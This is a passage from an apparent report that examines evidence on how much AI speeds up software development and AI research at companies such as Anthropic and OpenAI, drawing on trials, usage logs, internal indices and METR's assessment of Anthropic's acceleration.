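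A direct trial could be fairly small if the effect is large. METR's first trial used 246 tasks to estimate the ratio of completion times with and without AI, with a standard error of about 8%. If times for research bugs varied by the same amount, a trial with about 25 bugs would have an 80% chance of detecting that AI halves the time. Detecting a 10% saving would take about 1,100. The real numbers would probably be higher, because researchers can't forecast how long debugging will take as well as METR's developers could forecast ordinary tasks.

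To avoid the selection that spoiled METR's second trial, a laboratory would have to enter every bug in the trial as soon as someone noticed a strange result, before anyone knew whether an agent could solve it. Researchers would also have to accept working without AI on half of the bugs, perhaps for days. The laboratory would need to check each experiment again some weeks later to catch wrong diagnoses.

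## Records of software output and AI use

METR's second trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Studies of ordinary work records avoid this problem and cover far more people than the trials of experienced developers did. At one company, pull requests per developer doubled in about a year. A study of GitHub users links AI tools to almost three times as many saved code changes but only 30% more software releases. The people in these records chose when and how much to use AI, so part of each increase may have other causes.

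### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month and did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

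The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout raised their output by a factor of 2.3, so new hires don't explain the increase.

Developers don't seem to have responded to the public target by opening more pull requests without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

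Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests in the same analysis. The data don't show whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Longer pull requests are also weak evidence of more useful work, since AI-written code can be wordy. He and colleagues treat their checks as evidence that developers weren't gaming the target, not as a measure of the extra code's value.

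### How much of the doubling came from AI

Early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would exaggerate its effect. He and colleagues instead compare each developer with herself and allow for changes that affected everyone. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 25. Her output rose by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, a gain of 20%. The regression is

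log y = α + μ + β × AI + ε

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month, α is a constant for that developer, and μ is a constant for that month. AI is 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool. The rest works as in METR's regression, with e^β as the estimated effect.

Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It works if, without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in the same proportion as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that assumption. But a developer might start using AI in the same month that she begins a busy project or decides to aim for the target, and data from the earlier months wouldn't show this.

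The estimate depends heavily on the comparison.

| Comparison | Gain after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Developer's own earlier output, with one adjustment for the period after the mandate | 42% |
| Same, with a separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
| Only colleagues who had not yet adopted AI (two methods) | 14% and 18% |

Neither of the two lowest estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think both estimates are too low because these methods attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

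Their main estimate is higher, at 1.46 times as many pull requests by April 2026, because it includes a gain that grows as a developer accumulates AI-written code. Only about 12% comes from starting to use AI. The rest could partly reflect reverse causation, since a developer having a productive year will also accumulate more AI-written code. They therefore trust the direction of this effect more than its size.

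Dividing the raw 2.09-fold increase by 1.46 leaves a factor of 1.43 for whatever raised everyone's output. This could include benefits of AI that the method can't detect, such as faster reviews for people who don't write code with it. About a third of the supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. AI therefore probably raised output at this company, but the gain could be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 100%.

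He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was young, keen on AI and willing to pay for it. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. It also had a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI on large, mature projects. A company with newer models could still exceed the bound, because the data end before GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were released.

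### Who checked the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, human reviewers commented on only about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

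He and colleagues describe the merge rate as roughly steady, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. Developers opened a bug fix within a week more often after an AI-made pull request than after others, but they also opened new features more often, by almost the same margin, apparently because they were more active overall.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would not show damage that appears slowly. A merge is weaker evidence of quality when an AI reviewer has replaced a person, and people undo a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. In the invented example of the missing end marker, the library update in May would have counted as a successful merge, because nobody noticed the fault until June.

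### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is only one step towards software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. A commit is a set of related code changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a numbered, packaged version of the software.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who never did, and took the second developer's output from exactly a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same year could include hidden users. They divided each developer's weekly output by her average before adoption, then subtracted the match's ratio from the adopter's. If an adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 11 and her match goes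 from 4 to 4.4, the ratios are 2.2 and 1.1, so the estimated effect is 110%.

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished proposal.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
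|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects from different people, since the autocomplete users adopted that tool in 2022 and the others adopted agents in 2025. The often-quoted 180% rise in commits was therefore not observed in any one group of developers.

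The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, and the most active quarter made 62% more. Adding the three effects for the most active developers gives about 90% instead of 180%. Full-time engineers and researchers are probably more like this group than like people who commit code once every few weeks.

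People may also adopt a tool because they are about to start a burst of work. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines, had a lasting rise of about 23%. Even if the whole Docker effect came from such bursts, most of the 109% gain from interactive agents would remain.

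The effect on releases is less certain because it is much smaller. It was close to zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent. It was 29% for Claude Code, but the people who chose Claude Code may have been more skilled or more committed than the others, and the method can't separate the tool's effect from these differences between users.

Demirer and colleagues argue that the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release the code. This is plausible, and He's data show the same pressure on reviewers. But some of the shrinkage may come from how output is measured. An agent that writes longer code raises the line count without adding anything useful, while a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The release comparison also excludes most developers, because they had made no releases in the weeks before adoption, and it can't capture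 projects that take a year to finish. The 30% figure is therefore a rough measure of useful output, but it is good evidence that counting commits greatly overstates the gain.

### Practice or better models

In He's data, people produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months of AI use and almost twice as many after nine. Practice or better models could explain the growth. The nine-month figure also covers only people who had started by July 2025, and early adopters may get more out of AI than later ones.

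Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation for the increase. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. But the Claude Code users also had months of practice by November, which may matter more with an agent than with autocomplete.

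He and his colleagues tried to separate the two explanations but couldn't. When they added a fake model release to their statistical model, dated August 2025, a month with no launch, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

If better models caused most of the growth, data from 2025 understate what the same people could do with late-2026 models. If practice caused it, a laboratory that gives its researchers a new agent may have to wait most of a year for the full benefit, and a trial of a few weeks would miss it.

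### New apps without more users

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces up to May 2026. Launches accelerated sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose more mildly in Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or number of ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

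The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Total use could also stay flat while apps improve, because people have limited time for them. App stores also don't include internal software, such as the code an AI laboratory writes for its experiments. That code doesn't need to find customers, so the lack of growth in downloads is weak evidence about research, though the code still needs review.

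*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that developers have published new software packages faster since coding agents arrived, but cautions that this doesn't show how much of the software is usable or whether agents caused the increase.

The choice of what to count can reverse the result. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) follows open-source repositories instead of developers and finds that commits fell after AI adoption. Bug fixes made up a larger share of commits, apparently because the total had fallen. This and Demirer's result could both be true if developers used AI to start new projects and spent less time on old ones. *Evolving with AI* (2026) measures productivity by typed characters, which rose by 587 a month for AI users and 75 for non-users, but more typing can also mean more corrections.

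### Time estimates from conversations

Usage logs allow a more direct estimate of time saved. They contain some evidence of how long a person worked with AI, but not of how long the job would have taken without it, so researchers ask an AI model to guess that time.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a competent professional with the right background, and how long the user had spent on it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

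Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the time a developer would need, unaided, for 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with the actual times was 0.46 for Claude's estimates and 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude saw only a title and a description for each task, which made the test hard. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and it overestimated more often overall.

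The time with AI is harder to check, because Claude has no record of what a user does after the conversation ends. Suppose a professional would need 90 minutes for a task and the user spends 18 minutes in the chat. The saving appears to be 80%. If she then spends 40 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the real saving is 36%. If she is also faster than the typical professional and would have needed only an hour without AI, the saving is 3%. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates leave out work done after the conversation and may overstate the gain.

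### METR's analysis of its own transcripts

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies a stricter version of the method to 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. GPT-5 read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would have needed for the same work. METR instructed it to give no credit for failed or abandoned work. METR calculated the time spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message.

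The unaided time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time with AI, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

METR calls these ratios a soft upper bound on the true gain. The AI judge's time estimates were longer than people's in most of the 34 cases METR checked. Several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the judge's. They also used Claude Code mainly where they expected it to help, and sometimes on work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

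The method would be especially misleading for research debugging in two ways. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, so a convincing but wrong diagnosis of a silent bug would count as time saved. If a researcher spent half an hour reading training logs without typing a message, the measured time with AI would leave out most of that half hour.

The ratios also apply only to the hours people spent with Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who codes at four times her old speed for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. If she had always split her day this way, her gain on her old tasks would be even smaller, at 1.6 times, as with the engineer who writes documents and pull requests.

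Logs are still easy to collect, and they show which tasks people give to AI and how that changes over time. METR thinks its estimates are good enough to distinguish a person with no productivity gain from one with a tenfold gain, but not to measure either precisely. It suggests running the method alongside a randomised trial to measure how much the method overestimates gains. It also wants AI developers to publish similar estimates from their own staff's transcripts.

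## What AI laboratories report about their own research speed

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish measurements of how AI affects their own research, including some of their debugging. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily but still must step in on many of the longer tasks. Anthropic's staff believe AI makes them several times more productive. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up research itself, but Anthropic withheld most of the data behind it.

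### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern doesn't include a success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completes one three-day task in five or nine in ten. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result.

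Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for 24.8 hours (3.1 eight-hour days), or about one agent per person running around the clock. But an agent that spends six hours stuck in a loop adds as much to this total as one that spends six hours finding a bug. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

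The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not be the main cause. The record came soon after OpenAI had cut back reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for security reasons, so the count can evidently rise even while important work is paused.

OpenAI's most relevant evidence about research debugging is informal. Staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

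This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of time saved, but it doesn't show whether the agents' answers were right. A researcher whose job has crashed soon finds out if the advice was bad, but one with a silent bug may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

### How often agents succeed on researchers' tasks

OpenAI also measured how well agents handled its researchers' requests. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

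OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could distort the success rates. If agents clearly succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, clearly fail on 20, and the other 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%. Outcomes are probably uncertain more often for silent bugs than for most other work.

The intervention figure implies that the agents completed fewer than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, even if they succeeded on all of them. If they succeeded on 70%, they completed fewer than 35% without help. Help may take little time, however, and an agent that needs one short hint on a six-hour task can still save the researcher most of a day.

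In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents succeed without human help 80% of the time only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that this task length stayed flat from January to July.

Naam's estimate of a 15-minute 80% horizon is compatible with what OpenAI reports about interventions. On METR's logistic curve, with the steepness of 0.6 used in the earlier example, an agent with that horizon would succeed alone on about 37% of six-hour tasks, which is under the limit of one half. Any 80% horizon up to about 36 minutes would also fit, so this check supports a short horizon but does not confirm Naam's exact figure.

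His claim of no progress is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's rising success rates. Both could be true if success rose mainly on tasks where people helped, or on long tasks but not on the short ones that determine an 80% horizon. Researchers may also have started giving agents vaguer instructions and correcting them later, which would add interventions even if the agents were improving.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

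Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure may be too low, because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Google has given a similar figure, 75% of its new code.

Neither percentage measures how much faster anyone works. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30% of her time writing code, and Claude now does 80% of that writing without taking any of her time. She saves 24% of her time and works 1.3 times as fast. If she spends half of the saved time reviewing Claude's code, she works only 1.14 times as fast.

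Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Claude also reviews proposed code changes. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. The benefit of such reviews also depends on how many false alarms engineers would have to investigate.

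### Debugging and judgement in real sessions

Anthropic describes one case that closely resembles research debugging. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

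The task suited an agent because the crashes were obvious and Claude could easily test whether a change had stopped them. The figure of two to three days is an estimate, and Anthropic presumably chose a case that went well.

Anthropic's broader measure is the share of Claude Code sessions in which the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. For the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's standard is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, since OpenAI counts a task as successful even when a person had to intervene. But a Claude model judges the sessions, and it may miss the same errors as the agent. Anthropic also warns that the share can fluctuate in the short term because the kinds of work staff give Claude change over time.

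Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation, which is much of the skill in research debugging. The test used 129 moments from real sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour while working on problems such as a training run that kept crashing or a model that scored poorly on a benchmark. Each model received only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A Claude judge, which was given the session's outcome, compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

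These results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong on one decision in ten and made strong moves on the rest, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat them on about 24% of decisions. A model like that could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to follow its advice.

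Anthropic has also given agents an entire open research problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of a performance gap closed. Two researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times the 80 hours two people would work in a 40-hour week, and their computing cost about $18,000. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

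The agents in the shadow evaluations did much worse, probably in part because they had no comparable score to guide them. In Anthropic's project, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously.

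At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges the risks of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index would overstate Claude's part if staff wrote more messages about work they delegate to Claude than about work they do themselves.

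The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. Suppose that, for many tasks, Claude could do just under half of the work from a single prompt in February and just over half in August. Those tasks might all move from AL3 to AL4 even though Claude had improved only a little. The change could still matter to a researcher who no longer has to direct each step.

The index doesn't give a speed-up either. This example assumes that the percentages are shares of the time people used to need, with 26% of the work at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below AL3. It also assumes that work led by Claude (AL4) now takes a tenth of that time and that work below AL3 takes as long as before. If collaboration saves no time on the AL3 work, staff are 1.3 times as productive overall. If it makes that work four times as fast, they are 3.5 times as productive. Both results are compatible with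 the published index.

### What staff believe

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question concerned projects they would have worked on anyway, so it corresponds roughly to METR's measure of old tasks. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps, as METR's trials suggest.

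METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on an earlier staff survey. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

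By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures came from informal polls on Slack, and METR regards them as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that respondents put little effort into their answers and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

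### How to test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic can avoid relying on such impressions by measuring how quickly its models improve. It scores each model on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The simplest way to look for acceleration is to fit one trend to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it:

R = points gained per year after the date / points gained per year before it

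If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, R is 1.9. To estimate the acceleration due to AI, a tester also has to judge what share q of the extra progress AI caused:

a = 1 + q × (R − 1)

If q is 0.8, then a is 1.72. So a company's models can improve almost twice as fast as before without AI having doubled the speed. With the same q, a reaches 2 only when R reaches 2.25.

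The acceleration also has to last. Suppose progress continues at 10 points a year, but one unusually good model adds a one-time jump of 10 points. R is 2 for that year and falls back to 1 the year after. Testers therefore need results from several later models to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times.

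### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then studied the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Using Anthropic's index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall estimate for well-specified tasks was about twice the earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

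METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes new models that Anthropic hadn't released. As thezvi notes, a single jump with Mythos could explain the scores of the public models alone, but the internal models make that hard to believe. This is the sort of evidence needed to show that an acceleration has lasted, and outsiders would not have had it without METR's study.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. Researchers told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this could soon change.

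The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 12 points a year instead of 10, a later rate of 19 would be an acceleration of 1.6 times instead of 1.9. METR's estimate might also be too low, since automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view changed several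 times during the study.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that revealing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public must rely on METR's judgement of how much AI contributed, which is the most important question.

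There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Thezvi adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

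Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for managing risk as its models improve. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy, in the weeks after METR's report.

### How the figures fit together

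| Published figure | What it measures | Who or what made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of merged code | Lines written by Claude | Anthropic's attribution records |
| 26% of AI research and development | Work that Claude leads under supervision | Anthropic's models |
| 76% success on open-ended tasks | Sessions without corrections | A Claude model |
| Over half with an intervention | Successful OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours | An OpenAI classifier |
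| 4 and 12 times the output | Perceived personal productivity | Anthropic's staff |
| 1.9 times the earlier pace | Growth in test scores | METR, using Anthropic's data |

All of these could be roughly accurate about what they measure, except probably the staff estimates. Claude can write most of the code while people still spend their time deciding what to build and checking whether it works. An agent can lead a quarter of the work under supervision and still need a person to correct it.

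Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, used earlier, relates personal productivity to the pace of research. If computing power grows as it would have without AI, a fourfold gain in labour makes research 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain makes it 3.9 times as fast. For AI to make research 1.72 times as fast, researchers would need to be about 2.7 times as productive.

This suggests the fourfold estimate from March was too high but not absurd, while the twelvefold estimate is probably far too high as an average for Anthropic's research. The formula is only a rough guide, and test scores may not track research progress closely. Faster work may also take time to produce better models, so October's scores may not yet reflect what staff could do with October's best model.

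OpenAI's figures don't allow a similar estimate because they cover agent use and task success, but not the resulting pace of progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because the hardest work to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

### Whether the trend matters more than the level

Anthropic argues that the trend in these measurements matters more than their current values. Every capability it can measure has kept improving, including success on open-ended tasks and the quality of Claude's code. People still choose research directions better than Claude does, but Anthropic thinks judgement may be one more skill that AI systems lack at first and later learn. It also argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which doesn't need rare insight. If that is right, better research debugging would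 speed up a large part of the work.

A measured trend can also be accurate even if every success rate is off by the same amount. If a Claude judge always reports success rates ten points too high, a rise from 26% to 76% is still a real gain of 50 points. But if newer agents write more convincing explanations of wrong answers, the judge will miss more of their failures and overstate the gain. Anthropic could test for this by having people thoroughly check a random sample of sessions from each period, including later experiments that depended on them.

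Sceptics can reply that the skills improving fastest are the easiest to measure. In the shadow evaluations, agents were weak at deciding which experiments would settle a question, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is for well-specified tasks. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of its researchers' agent use in August 2026, though every category of use had grown since January. This could be because agents are bad at planning or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

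The companies' interests make outside checks especially important. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its report, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors as well as regulation, which some of the companies say they want. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its research figures on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wants companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data.
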